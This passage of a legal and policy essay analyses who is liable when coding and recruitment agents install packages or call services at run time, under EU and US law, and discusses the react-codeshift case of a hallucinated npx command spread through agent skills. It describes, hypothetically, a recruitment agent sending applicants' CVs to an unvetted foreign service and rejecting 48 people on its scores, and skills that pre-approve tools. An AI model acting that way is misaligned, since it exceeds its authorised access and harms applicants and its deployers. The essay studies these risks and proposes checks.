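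Suppose instead that it is 2027 and the firm is in Germany. Its agent has installed a version of the PDF package with a publicly known vulnerability, although a safe version was available. An attacker uses the flaw to plant malicious code in the firm's invoices, and a customer who opens one at home loses ten years of family photos. She can claim the cost of recovering them, but if she can restore them from a backup for free, she may have no financial loss to claim.

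### When a bad choice reveals a defect

A product is defective if it is less safe than the law requires or than the public at large is entitled to expect, regardless of what the particular customer expected. A court must consider, among other things, how people can be expected to use the product, which other products they will probably use with it, and whether it meets cybersecurity requirements. A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so stating in the manual that the agent may install unsafe packages would not protect the agent's maker.

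Choosing packages is an ordinary use of a coding agent, so the maker can hardly argue that this particular choice was unforeseeable. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for behaviour that causes harm.

The maker's better argument is that nobody is entitled to expect a perfect record. People also choose versions with known vulnerabilities, and Singla and colleagues found that agents do so only slightly more often. If the public has to accept this from human programmers, it may have to accept it from agents too. But people skip checking for vulnerabilities because it is tedious, and tedium is no reason for a program to skip it. The public could reasonably expect an agent to make one database query before it installs something.

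A single bad installation doesn't prove a defect. If an attacker had hijacked a well-known package an hour earlier, a careful programmer would probably have installed it too. Installing a version that a public database already listed as vulnerable is stronger evidence of a defect, because the agent, or the harness around it, skipped an easy check that would have found the problem.

A maker can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That defence would be weak here because the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, even if the maker was unaware of it, and researchers have published measurements of how often agents accept vulnerable versions. The maker also can't reduce its liability by blaming the attacker. It could point to the customer's own negligence, such as failing to install an update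 that would have prevented the damage, but the owner's mistakes don't count as the customer's negligence.

### Whether a package adopted after sale is part of the agent

The customer could also argue that the package was a component of the agent. A manufacturer is liable for damage from a defective component that became part of its product, or connected to it, within the manufacturer's control. The agent's maker could then be liable for the flaw in the package, and the customer would not have to criticise how the agent chose it.

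This argument doesn't suit the PDF package well, because the package became part of the website. It works better for a skill that the agent loads or a tool server that it calls, since these extend the agent itself. Even then, the connection must have been within the maker's control. Under the European Union's definition, this means the maker either made the connection or authorised or consented to a third party making it.

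The recitals give the example of a smart television whose maker presents it as including a video app, which the buyer has to download from another company's website after the purchase. The television's maker is still liable for defects in the app. But a maker doesn't consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid others.

An agent's maker will say that it only made connections possible. That defence is convincing when a user picks a tool server from a catalogue, but less so when the maker's own product does the picking, because then nobody else made the choice. The maker could reply that the firm using the agent made the connection, since it started the agent and set its permissions, just as a carpenter, not the hammer's manufacturer, drives in a nail.

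The maker probably has the stronger argument for an open catalogue, because it doesn't present millions of third-party packages as part of its agent. A skill marketplace that the maker runs and advertises as a feature is much closer to the television's video app.

The maker might argue instead that the firm changed the agent by letting it take on new tools. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes its manufacturer. Unless other safety rules set a different threshold, a modification is substantial only if the maker's initial risk assessment did not foresee it and it creates or increases a hazard. Makers design agents to take on new tools, so they would struggle to argue that they hadn't foreseen such a change.

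How duties shift as an agent changes is still an open question. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of thirty experts. Its list of problems for future research includes how oversight duties change when someone connects an agent to new tools.

### A paid package and a volunteer's package

The firm may itself be a manufacturer. The definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, and the Directive covers products that a business puts into service without selling them. The website is software that customers use over a network, so a court could treat it as such a product. The owner would then have manufactured a product by typing a request for an invoice button, and the package would be a component that her firm integrated.

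Januschewsky (2026) writes from a similar position in *Neue Produkthaftung*, as an Austrian communications professional who builds software with Claude Code and is about to release a first app to other users. Januschewsky argues that the new liability rules matter more than the EU's AI Act for small firms that build their own software.

Who else is liable depends on who published the package. The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. Publishing such software in an open repository doesn't make a volunteer a manufacturer. If a business builds the volunteer's package into a product and puts that product on the market, the business, not the volunteer, is liable for the package's defects.

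| Party | Package sold by a company | Volunteer's free package |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Liable if the package is defective | Not liable |
| The firm, if it manufactured the website | Also liable, but may recover money from the publisher | Liable, and can't recover from the volunteer under the Directive |
| The agent's maker | Liable if the agent is defective, or if the package counts as its component | The same |

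The customer could claim the full amount from any liable party and leave the liable parties to divide it among themselves. With the volunteer's package, she may have only the firm and the agent's maker to pursue. If the website is not a product and the agent is not defective, she has nobody to claim from.

The exemption for volunteers is sensible. People who give code away earn nothing from it and can't know who will use it, and the threat of liability might stop them from sharing. The exemption also places liability on the business that chose to build on free code and could have examined it first. In the invoice example, however, nobody at the firm made that choice, and the agent may not have considered who would be liable.

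An agent can't tell from the price alone whether a package was supplied commercially. A company that supplies a package free of charge as part of its business can still be liable. A publisher that asks for personal data in exchange is also acting commercially, unless it uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. The firm's legal position can therefore be quite different depending on which of two free npm packages the agent installs.

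### Proving the defect

A customer with a ruined photo collection can't know how an agent at the firm chose a package. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the Directive lets a court order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, including documents it must compile for the purpose. If the maker refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective.

If the case is still excessively difficult to prove because of its technical complexity, the claimant only has to show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the damage. The European Union gives the example of having to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

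A court may also find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Many users run the same version of an agent, so one successful case might help many others. But makers update their agents so often that the next claimant may have been harmed by a different version.

### Late laws and a withdrawn proposal

EU countries have to write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, lists only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Twelve other countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had shown no public progress. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that Germany's parliament passed its law in October. Januschewsky found no government bill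 in Austria's parliament five days before the deadline. A directive does not normally bind private companies until a country has adopted it, so a customer in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on the old rules until it does.

The national laws will also differ somewhat. Finland will not let makers plead that nobody could have discovered the defect, and Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals may make it easier for claimants to benefit from the presumptions.

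A companion law would have helped people whose losses the Directive leaves out, such as the customers with leaked addresses. The European Commission proposed this law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 to make claims based on carelessness easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want AI liability legislation back, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari considers the AI Act sufficient.

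Kim van Sparrentak, a Green MEP, compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable. The comparison works for an agent's own code but is weaker for what the agent installs, because the agent's developer did not choose those components the way a charger's manufacturer chooses its parts.

### The American test: a reasonable alternative design

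American courts often judge a product's design by comparing it with a safer alternative. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 summary of product liability law, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting that alternative made the product not reasonably safe. Courts in some states instead consider what an ordinary consumer would expect, which is closer to the European test. This part of the law developed around physical goods, but the American law firm FKKS thinks some claims about agents may fit it. The firm expects claimants to argue that an agent lacked guardrails or should have required human approval for high-stakes actions.

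An automatic check before installation is an obvious candidate for the alternative design, and the short program that researchers built for Claude Code shows that such a check is feasible. A claimant would also have to show that the check would have prevented her loss, which depends on what went wrong.

| What the agent installed | Would that check have stopped it? | Case for a design defect |
|---|---|---|
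| A version with a listed vulnerability, when a fix existed | Yes, by consulting a vulnerability database | Strong |
| A malicious package that an attacker registered last week under an invented name | Yes, because it blocks packages less than 30 days old | Strong |
| A malicious release of an established package, a few hours old | Probably not | Weak, unless waiting a few days was a reasonable alternative |
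| A package with a flaw that nobody had discovered | No | Very weak |

The maker could fairly object that the check is only a research prototype and would wrongly block some new packages, but these limitations don't make it an unreasonable design. Weighing a precaution's burden against the harm it prevents is much like applying the Learned Hand test for negligence, so American design-defect law depends more on fault than its reputation suggests.

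The claimant should probably argue that the defect is in the harness rather than the model. Adding a check to the harness is a more attractive alternative design than training the model to stop inventing package names, because the check leaves the model unchanged, while the training can make it worse at programming.

European law gives the alternative design less weight. A product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so a rival agent's built-in check would not by itself prove a defect. But as more agents come with such checks, people become entitled to expect them.

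The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim for harm from AI systems.

### What terms of service can exclude

Software makers usually offer their products "as is" and limit what they will pay if something goes wrong. The MIT License, a common licence for free packages, does this. FKKS expects companies that sell AI agents to disclaim liability, cap damages and make customers responsible for legal compliance. The sellers may also make human oversight a condition of the contract, and an owner who had switched off approvals might then be in breach.

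According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan makes customers bear the losses its AI agent causes. The Directive would not make the bank liable for money the agent loses, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses.

The customer who lost her photos never agreed to the agent's terms, so they don't bind her. Under the Directive, the terms couldn't limit her claim even if she had agreed to them, so a person who uses a coding agent at home, clicks "I agree" and loses her own photos keeps her full claim against the maker. FKKS points out that in the United States, too, a contract between a business and its AI supplier does not bind consumers.

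The firm is in a worse position because the Directive's ban on exclusions protects only the injured person. If the firm has to compensate the customer and then tries to recover the money from the agent's maker, the terms the owner accepted may limit or exclude its claim.

The same can happen with a paid package. The Directive expressly allows a small software company and a business that builds on its code to agree that the business will not seek to recover money from the software company. An agent that accepts the package's terms could agree to this on the firm's behalf, and the owner might find out only after she has paid for the photos.

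## Knowing one's suppliers: European duties on whoever assembles the system

Product liability determines who pays after a product has done harm. Three other European laws, the AI Act, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Cyber Resilience Act, require companies to know their suppliers, or to check what those suppliers provide, in advance. These duties are manageable when a person picks the suppliers before the system starts work, but much harder to meet when an agent picks them at run time, while it is working.

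The AI Act's strictest duties cover only certain sensitive uses, such as recruitment, so the invoice button doesn't show the problem well. Suppose a Spanish software company sells a recruitment agent, and a supermarket chain uses it to hire a store manager. Overnight, the agent narrows 400 applicants down to 60 and looks for a better way to compare them. In a public catalogue, it finds a service that scores people's personalities from their writing, run by a company outside Europe that neither the software company nor the supermarket has heard of. The agent sends the service the 60 applicants' CVs and cover letters, rejects the 48 with the lowest scores, and leaves the hiring manager with 12 names in the morning.

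### Which agents are high-risk, and from when

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's general definitions are broad enough to cover them, so the ordinary rules apply. The heaviest rules are for high-risk systems, which are either safety-related parts of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or systems intended for a use listed in Annex III. That list includes filtering job applications but not writing software, so the firm with the invoice button would normally have no high-risk duties.

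A system's intended purpose depends largely on how its seller describes it. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, an agent marketed as suitable for almost anything counts as high-risk unless the seller consistently excludes high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes those uses. The guidelines are not binding and will not become so when the Commission adopts a final version.

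According to Inside Privacy's *EU AI Act Update*, the draft also treats AI components as one system if they interact and their combined outputs materially influence a high-risk decision. This expressly includes agents. A component that does only preparatory work doesn't qualify for an exemption on its own unless it is genuinely separable. On this reading, the testing service became part of a high-risk system when the agent used its scores to reject people.

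None of the high-risk duties apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. One reason was that the technical standards were late. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The software company therefore has a year to prepare its recruitment agent, but few detailed instructions for doing so.

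### A written agreement with each supplier

Under the AI Act, a company that develops a system and sells it under its own name is the provider. In the example, the software company is the provider and the supermarket is the deployer. The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks and make sure it is accurate and secure, which is difficult if the system relies on other companies' tools.

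Article 25(4) is meant to help providers get what they need from suppliers to comply. The amended text, in the European Commission's *Article 25*, requires a written agreement between the provider and anyone who supplies a tool, service, component or model for the system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs. Suppliers that offer their tools to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, but the exemption doesn't cover general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind most agents.

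| Part of the recruitment agent | Written agreement required? |
|---|---|
| A language model from a commercial developer | Yes |
| A language model under an open-source licence | Yes |
| A paid service that reads CVs, chosen by the software company | Yes |
| A free, open-source package that extracts text from PDFs | No |
| The testing service that the agent found | Yes, if one reads the text literally |

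The exemption doesn't relax the provider's own duties. If the open-source package garbles foreign names and the agent ranks applicants with those names lower, the software company has to find this out without any right to the publisher's help.

The testing service would not be exempt even if it were free, because free use of a website is not an open-source licence to its code. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, points out that a provider can hardly get a written agreement from a web service that its agent contacts only at run time. The service's operator may not even know that a high-risk system is using it.

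The agent may have accepted the service's standard terms, but such terms rarely entitle a provider of recruitment software to the test results and technical access it needs. They may also prohibit using the service for hiring.

Schnurr proposes to limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. Each of those suppliers would collect what it needs from its own suppliers. The limit makes good sense for a search engine, which might otherwise owe information to the maker of every recruitment agent that ran a query. It works badly for the testing service, which had more influence than any other supplier on who got an interview but would owe nobody an explanation, because there was no signed contract. Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank, in a project that received support or input from Apple and Microsoft, among others. Large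 technology companies would benefit from a narrow duty on suppliers, though that doesn't make the proposal wrong.

A narrower duty on suppliers would also not change the provider's duties. The software company would still have to show that its agent is accurate, and it can't do that for a test it has never seen. Its safest course is to let the agent use only services the company has already examined, with an agreement wherever the Act requires one.

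### When a new tool counts as a modification

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must make sure the system has passed a conformity assessment, a documented check that it meets the Act's requirements. Providers often carry out this check themselves. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the earlier assessment did not foresee and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

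If a deployer or another third party makes the change, it becomes the provider, with all of a provider's duties. The original provider loses that role but has to cooperate with the new one. Since the July amendments, cooperation expressly includes handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and ways the system can fail, and giving access for testing. The original provider does not have to cooperate if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

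Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a retailer that buys a system for ranking outside applicants for junior jobs. Its personnel department starts using the system to decide promotions, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. Together, these changes probably amount to a substantial modification, so the retailer would become the provider. It is harder to classify smaller changes, such as retraining the model on last year's applications or lowering the score needed to reach the shortlist.

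Schnurr lists new external tools among the changes that can alter a system's risks. If the supermarket's personnel department had connected the testing service, the supermarket would probably have become the provider of the modified agent. But the agent connected the service itself, so the supermarket can argue that it used the agent exactly as sold. The software company can argue that it never chose the service. The supermarket has the better argument, because the software company built an agent that can add services by itself and, as the existing provider, is already responsible for keeping the agent within the limits of its assessment.

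The answer is less clear if the supermarket had only given its staff a general office assistant, and the assistant began ranking applicants without being told to. Someone who changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk also becomes its provider. Here, nobody decided to change the purpose. Schnurr concludes that the rule is not well suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour. The Commission's draft guidelines might still make the assistant's seller responsible if the seller had advertised it for practically any office task.

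### Agentic Tool Sovereignty

Some critics think these problems go deeper than unclear wording. Jones (2025) introduced the term "Agentic Tool Sovereignty" in an article of that name on the European Law Blog. Jones asks whether anyone can keep lawful control over the tools an agent calls, especially when foreign companies run them. Donnelly summarises the argument and replies to it in *The EU AI Act bends for agentic AI. It need not break*.

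Jones considers the Act's compliance rules "structurally inadequate" for agents that call other companies' tools across borders. A written agreement requires the two companies to have a relationship already, but an agent that picks a tool at run time creates the relationship by using the tool. Responsibility is then scattered among the model's developer, the company that built the agent, the deployer and the tool's operator, which Jones calls a "many hands problem". None of the four fully knows what the agent decided or where the data went.

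Donnelly, writing on the blog of Enzai, which sells software for managing AI compliance, replies that critics conflate two questions, one of which is whether the Act covers agents at all. Donnelly argues that it clearly does, because it defines AI systems by what they do rather than how they are built. The definition includes systems with "varying levels of autonomy" whose decisions can influence "physical or virtual environments", and an agent that sends emails or runs code easily fits it.

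Donnelly concedes that the Act's duties do not work well for agents in many respects. A provider needs a new assessment after each substantial modification. Counting every call to a new service as one would be absurd, but counting none would let the agent's risks change greatly without any assessment. Donnelly thinks the Commission could address this through guidance on when a new tool counts, and that technical standards could specify how people should oversee very autonomous systems. New legislation would be needed to give duties to operators who do not know that agents are calling their tools, and to replace one-time assessment with continuous assessment.

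A change is substantial only if it affects compliance or purpose, so the dilemma about new tools is less severe than it sounds. Switching from one calendar service to another affects neither. Adding a personality test that determines who gets an interview may well make the rankings less accurate or discriminate against some applicants. Somebody still has to tell the two kinds of change apart, which is difficult in practice because an agent may call hundreds of services in a night.

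Donnelly and Jones reach different conclusions, but both regard the missing agreement as a gap in the law. The requirement for an agreement could also work as a prohibition. If a provider needs an agreement with every supplier of this kind and can't get one from a stranger, its agent is not allowed to use strangers' services for high-risk work. The provider can comply by having the harness block any service that isn't on an approved list. This would make the agent less useful, but a supermarket can still hire a manager without a personality test from an unknown supplier.

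Jones's concern is more persuasive about enforcement. Spanish regulators can inspect the software company, but they may have no practical power over the testing service, and the rejected applicants don't know it exists. *AI Agents Across the Atlantic* likewise warns that relying on foreign-controlled services makes accountability uneven, and it finds that neither European nor American law fully covers the problem.

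### Choosing from a documented catalogue

A provider can settle many of these questions in advance. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ways an agent can change after it goes on sale, and the law treats them differently. The law firm Bristows summarises the distinction in *Spotlight on agentic AI*.

The easiest case is behaviour that the provider anticipated, such as choosing a tool from a documented catalogue. Suppose the software company had listed five testing services, tried the agent with each and described the results in its conformity assessment. The agent's choice among the five would not be a modification, because the assessment covered it. Further training that changes the model after the sale may be a substantial modification if the provider didn't anticipate it in the assessment.

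Smith, one of the co-authors, writes in a shorter guide, *AI Agents Under EU Law*, that new, unplanned patterns of tool use are the hardest case. A provider that can't detect and describe such a pattern can't show that the agent is still the system it assessed. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways that can't be traced cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. Smith recommends limited tool catalogues, memory that investigators can replay and automatic comparison of the agent's behaviour with the original assessment.

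The distinction gives providers a workable rule, but the rule depends on what they put in the catalogue. Schnurr observes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment. A company that listed "any service in the public registry" would document that it intended to use unknown tools, but it would learn nothing about them. To justify treating a tool choice as foreseen, the provider must have examined the options, or at least set conditions that a program can check before each call.

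A catalogue's entries can also change after they are listed. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses several AI systems from different companies. One estimates each patient's surgical risk, and others use that estimate to advise on anaesthetic doses or decide when to raise an alarm after the operation. The first company releases a planned update that makes its estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The update is probably not a substantial modification of that system, but the others may now receive numbers outside the range they were tested on, so the alarm system could get worse even though nobody has changed it. A listed testing service could change its scoring in the same way, so the software company would need notice of changes as well as information about the original version.

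An agent can also use an approved tool in a way that nobody approved. If the recruitment agent may search the web for salary levels, it could also search for applicants' photographs. A list of permitted tools would not reveal this, but a rule about what the agent may send to each tool could prevent it.

### The applicants' data

The testing service could cause the supermarket legal trouble before December 2027, because the GDPR already applies. Under the GDPR, the controller is whoever decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor is a company that handles the data on the controller's behalf. The supermarket is the controller of the applicants' data. If the software company runs the agent for the supermarket, it is a processor, and another company that it brings in to handle the same data is a sub-processor.

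Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a processor needs the controller's written authorisation before it engages a sub-processor. The authorisation can name particular companies or be general. If it is general, the processor must tell the controller before adding or replacing a sub-processor, so that the controller can object. The sub-processor must accept, by contract, the same data protection obligations as the processor. If the sub-processor fails to meet them, the processor remains fully liable to the controller.

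Suppose the supermarket gave a general authorisation and received a list of seven sub-processors that doesn't include the testing service. The agent found the service during the night and sent it the CVs seconds later, so the supermarket had no chance to object, and the service never accepted the required obligations. A general authorisation makes it easier to add suppliers, but the processor must still give notice.

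If the service is outside Europe, personal data may be sent to it only if the Commission recognises the destination's data protection as adequate or the sender uses another permitted route, most commonly standard contract clauses. An agent could check the Commission's list of adequate countries, but if the country isn't on it, the agent would usually need a contract that nobody has signed.

The roles might also be different from what they seem. If the supermarket ran the agent entirely on its own computers, the software company might never handle the data, and the supermarket would have engaged the testing service without the required contract. If the service kept the CVs to improve its own product, it would be a controller for that purpose. The supermarket would then need a legal basis for giving the service the data, and it is hard to think of a good one.

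Data protection authorities have given little weight to the argument that the agent acted by itself. Nannini and colleagues describe guidance that the Spanish authority published in February 2026, which states that an agent's autonomy doesn't displace the responsibility of the controller that deploys it and determines the purpose. The Dutch authority warned the same month that organisations remain fully accountable for highly autonomous agents with broad access to their systems.

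The Spanish guidance also adopts a rule of thumb from security engineering that, without human oversight, an agent should not combine untrusted input, access to sensitive data and actions that affect people. The recruitment agent combines all three, since it reads documents written by strangers, holds applicants' personal details and rejects people. A hiring manager who approved each new service before any data left would have prevented the transfer, but the manager only reviewed the 12 names the next morning, after the data had gone.

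### Due diligence without an agreement

The Cyber Resilience Act may not cover the recruitment agent. It applies to software and hardware products that connect to a device or network, and Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent offered only as a web service may fall outside it. The Act does cover a coding agent sold as a command-line program or code editor extension, so it applies to many agents that the AI Act doesn't treat as high-risk.

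Article 13(5) of the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence when they integrate third-party components, so that these don't compromise the product's cybersecurity. This duty expressly includes free and open-source components from volunteers, unlike the AI Act's duty to make written agreements. The recitals suggest several ways to meet it, depending on the risk, such as checking whether a component receives regular security updates, checking whether public databases list vulnerabilities in it, or running further security tests.

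The main duties under the Cyber Resilience Act apply from 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026. The Commission's July 2026 guidance contains 67 practical examples and discusses open-source software and substantial modifications, a concept also used in the AI Act.

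Suppose a company uses a coding agent to write an accounting program and sells the program as a download. Every package the agent adds becomes a component of the product. As the manufacturer, the company has the same duty to check a package whether a programmer or an agent picked it. Leaving the checking to the agent would be unwise, since agents rarely check versions for known flaws unless told to. An automatic lookup before installation would cover part of the checking, and the company could keep the result as evidence.

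This duty suits agents better than the AI Act's, which requires a written agreement and so depends on a second party's consent. A manufacturer can investigate a package without its publisher's cooperation, and a program can do much of the investigating in the seconds before installation. However, a one-sided check reveals only what is visible from outside, so it can show that a package has a known flaw but not how a remote testing service calculates its scores.

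The law is less clear about packages that a coding agent installs on a customer's laptop after the sale. As under product liability law, the agent's maker can argue that these belong to the customer's project, not its own product. But the maker must also assess the cybersecurity risks of the product's foreseeable use, which includes installing packages. Nannini and colleagues note that the planned standards for particular product types cover browsers, password managers and routers, among others, but not AI agents. Agent makers will have to assess themselves against more general standards.

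The Cyber Resilience Act is also limited to security. A high-risk AI system that meets its requirements counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements to the same extent. Compliance would not help applicants if a secure personality test rejected them for bad reasons.

### Official guidance on agents' tools

The Commission has said little so far about agents that choose their own tools, and describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary". It is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which would be the natural place to explain whether calling a tool at run time requires a written agreement and when adding a new tool counts as a substantial modification. Tech Policy Press' *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* argues that the technical standards should also address agents explicitly, ideally before the high-risk duties begin.

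Guidance elsewhere is more direct but voluntary. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which the government launched in January 2026, recommends limiting an agent's access to tools and data and restricting it to approved services. Guidance from the US agency CISA also favours lists of approved tools. Both are easier to follow than Article 25 because they do not require an agreement with each supplier, but they give the deployer no right to information from the companies on the list.

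In Britain and the EU, an agent's legal duties depend on what it does, where it operates and who uses it, according to the law firm Mishcon's *Agentic AI and cybersecurity* (2026). A new tool can therefore trigger a law that nobody had considered, as the testing service did when it took the applicants' data out of Europe. Nannini and colleagues advise providers to start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. The inventory stays accurate only if the agent needs somebody's approval to add to it. For the recruitment agent, the software company could use a harness that blocks unlisted services and name an employee to review requests to add one.

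## Answerability: whether anyone is left to hold responsible

A company can assign an employee to review the components its agent adds only if it notices that the agent is adding them. In January 2026, a security researcher found the name of a nonexistent package in hundreds of software projects. A language model had apparently made up the name, and as far as anyone can tell, no person chose it.

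### The react-codeshift case

In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen, of the security company Aikido, describes searching for npx commands that call packages nobody has published. The npx tool, a companion to npm, fetches a package and runs it straight away. One name, react-codeshift, appeared in more than 200 GitHub repositories. It looks like a blend of two real tools for updating old code, jscodeshift and react-codemod.

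Eriksen traced every copy to one change that someone made to a project on 17 October 2025. The change added 47 skills written by a language model, at least two of which instructed agents to run react-codeshift. Eriksen saw no sign that a person had reviewed them. Other users then made about 100 direct copies of the project, one user put the text into more than 30 repositories, and somebody translated it into Japanese. When Eriksen registered the name react-codeshift with an empty package on 14 January 2026, 237 repositories contained it.

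A new package that nobody wants usually gets 60 to 100 downloads on its first day, from automated scanners and mirrors, and then none. This one got about 74 on its first day, then one to four a day for the five days Eriksen reports. He concludes that agents were following the skills, which is the most likely explanation, although a person pasting the command from a skill would have produced the same download. Nobody was harmed, because no attacker had registered the name first.

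Suppose a thief had registered the package name, and the agent at the firm with the invoice button had loaded one of these skills to modernise the website. The thief would now have the customer list. One model made up the name, and another ran the command. Somebody published the skills, perhaps without reading them, and others passed them on. The agent or the owner approved the installation when npx prompted for confirmation. Everyone involved could blame someone else for the theft.

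### The argument that nobody is responsible

Some philosophers think that in such cases there may be nobody to blame. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, made the classic argument for this in 2004, about machines that learn while they work. It runs roughly as follows:

1. It is just to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose differently.
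2. With an ordinary machine, the manual passes control from the maker to the operator by specifying how the machine will behave. The operator is responsible for normal operation and the maker for flaws.
3. A learning machine changes its behaviour in response to its surroundings, so neither the maker nor the operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
4. People often can't supervise it, because it is too fast, has information they lack, or works where no expert is available.
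5. Nobody therefore has enough control over some of its actions to be justly held responsible for them.

One of Matthias's examples is an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The lift had adjusted its own program to the building's traffic, and its maker could not have foreseen the delay. Matthias thinks the responsibility gap will keep growing because society can't do without such machines.

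A coding agent's model doesn't normally learn from the firm's work in this way, but the third premise still applies. The agent's actions depend on what it reads, and neither the model's developer nor the owner had read the skill.

The usual reply is that someone always set the permissions, since an agent can run npx only if a person has allowed it, either directly or by leaving a permissive default in place. Matthias anticipates a version of this reply. He accepts that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but calls this "a different point". It does differ from the question of who controlled a particular act, but it is more useful for accountability, because people had time to think before they let agents run packages unchecked.

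Matthias also rejects statistics as an answer, because knowing that 97 percent of lifts run close to their best doesn't rule out an error. But people can guard against an error without predicting it. Before January, a registry lookup would have shown that react-codeshift didn't exist, whatever led the model to invent it. Such a check also weakens the fourth premise, which considers only supervision by human experts.

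The reply that someone set the permissions is weaker than it seems, because that person may be a stranger to the user. A skill can include a list of pre-approved tools. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people configure coding agents, reports that Claude Code lets the agent use those tools without asking the user until she sends her next message. Her own prohibitions still apply, but the skill's publisher has set part of her permissions.

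Permissions are also easy to misread. Kapner and colleagues at first mistakenly classed one type of permission for "find", a file-searching program, as letting an agent run any command. A second program they wrote to check their results contained the same mistake, and correcting it removed 62 findings. If specialists can misunderstand a setting, the owner's choice of it is weak evidence that she knew what she was allowing.

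A gap in responsibility remains when everyone took reasonable care, for example if the firm's agent installed a well-known package an hour after a thief had hijacked it. The thief is to blame, but perhaps nobody else is. Matthias describes a similar case without any learning machine, in which a technician on Earth loses a remote-controlled vehicle in a Martian sandstorm and society bears the cost. The gap also exists with human programmers, so the agent did not create it. The react-codeshift case is different because several people could have found the mistake with a single lookup.

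### Many hands

When several people could have prevented a failure, it is hard to say which of them is morally responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), writing about decisions to which many officials contribute in different ways.

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed four barriers to accountability for computer systems: many hands, treating software errors as inevitable, blaming the computer, and claiming ownership of software while refusing liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, updates the list for machine learning. It points out that when a system is built from other people's components, the many hands include everyone who worked on each component. It nevertheless treats tracing the harm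 as a solvable technical problem.

This problem became apparent in early 2026, when several companies responded to reports about invented names by saying someone else was responsible. The problem is hard because each company was partly right.

One option is to hold only organisations responsible. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, objects that this either blames all their members equally or excuses them all. He suggests describing the failure more narrowly. No individual caused the whole spread of react-codeshift, but somebody published 47 skills without trying the commands in them. Not knowing the details doesn't excuse people who should have expected that kind of fault. Researchers had already measured how often models invent package names, so in October 2025 a harness maker had good reason to expect a command with an invented name in it, though a hobbyist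 sharing skills had less reason to.

What counts as an unavoidable error also changes over time. Cooper and colleagues note that new debugging tools can make a once unavoidable mistake count as careless. Models may keep inventing package names for years, but it is already easy to check a name before running the install command.

Even when a careful search identifies the individuals involved, the harm can be far greater than anyone's fault. A person who copied a folder of skills made a small mistake, and it would be absurd to blame them for every theft that followed. Thompson therefore recommends appointing people to be responsible for the system's design from then on. If they neglect it, it will be clear whom to hold accountable for the next failure, however many others contributed.

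This is possible only if an investigation identifies individual decisions. Thompson criticises the commission on the 11 September 2001 attacks for blaming a general "failure of imagination" and declining to single out officials, which left readers of its report unable to tell which jobs needed to change. A report on the firm's leak would have the same weakness if its only finding was that "a malicious package was installed".

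It also matters who can demand an explanation. Cooper and colleagues draw on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, and the forum can question it, judge it and perhaps impose consequences. The firm's customers could turn to a court or a data protection authority. The react-codeshift case had no such forum. Eriksen could publish the findings but could not require anyone to explain why the skills had been released unchecked.

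### Blaming the nearest person

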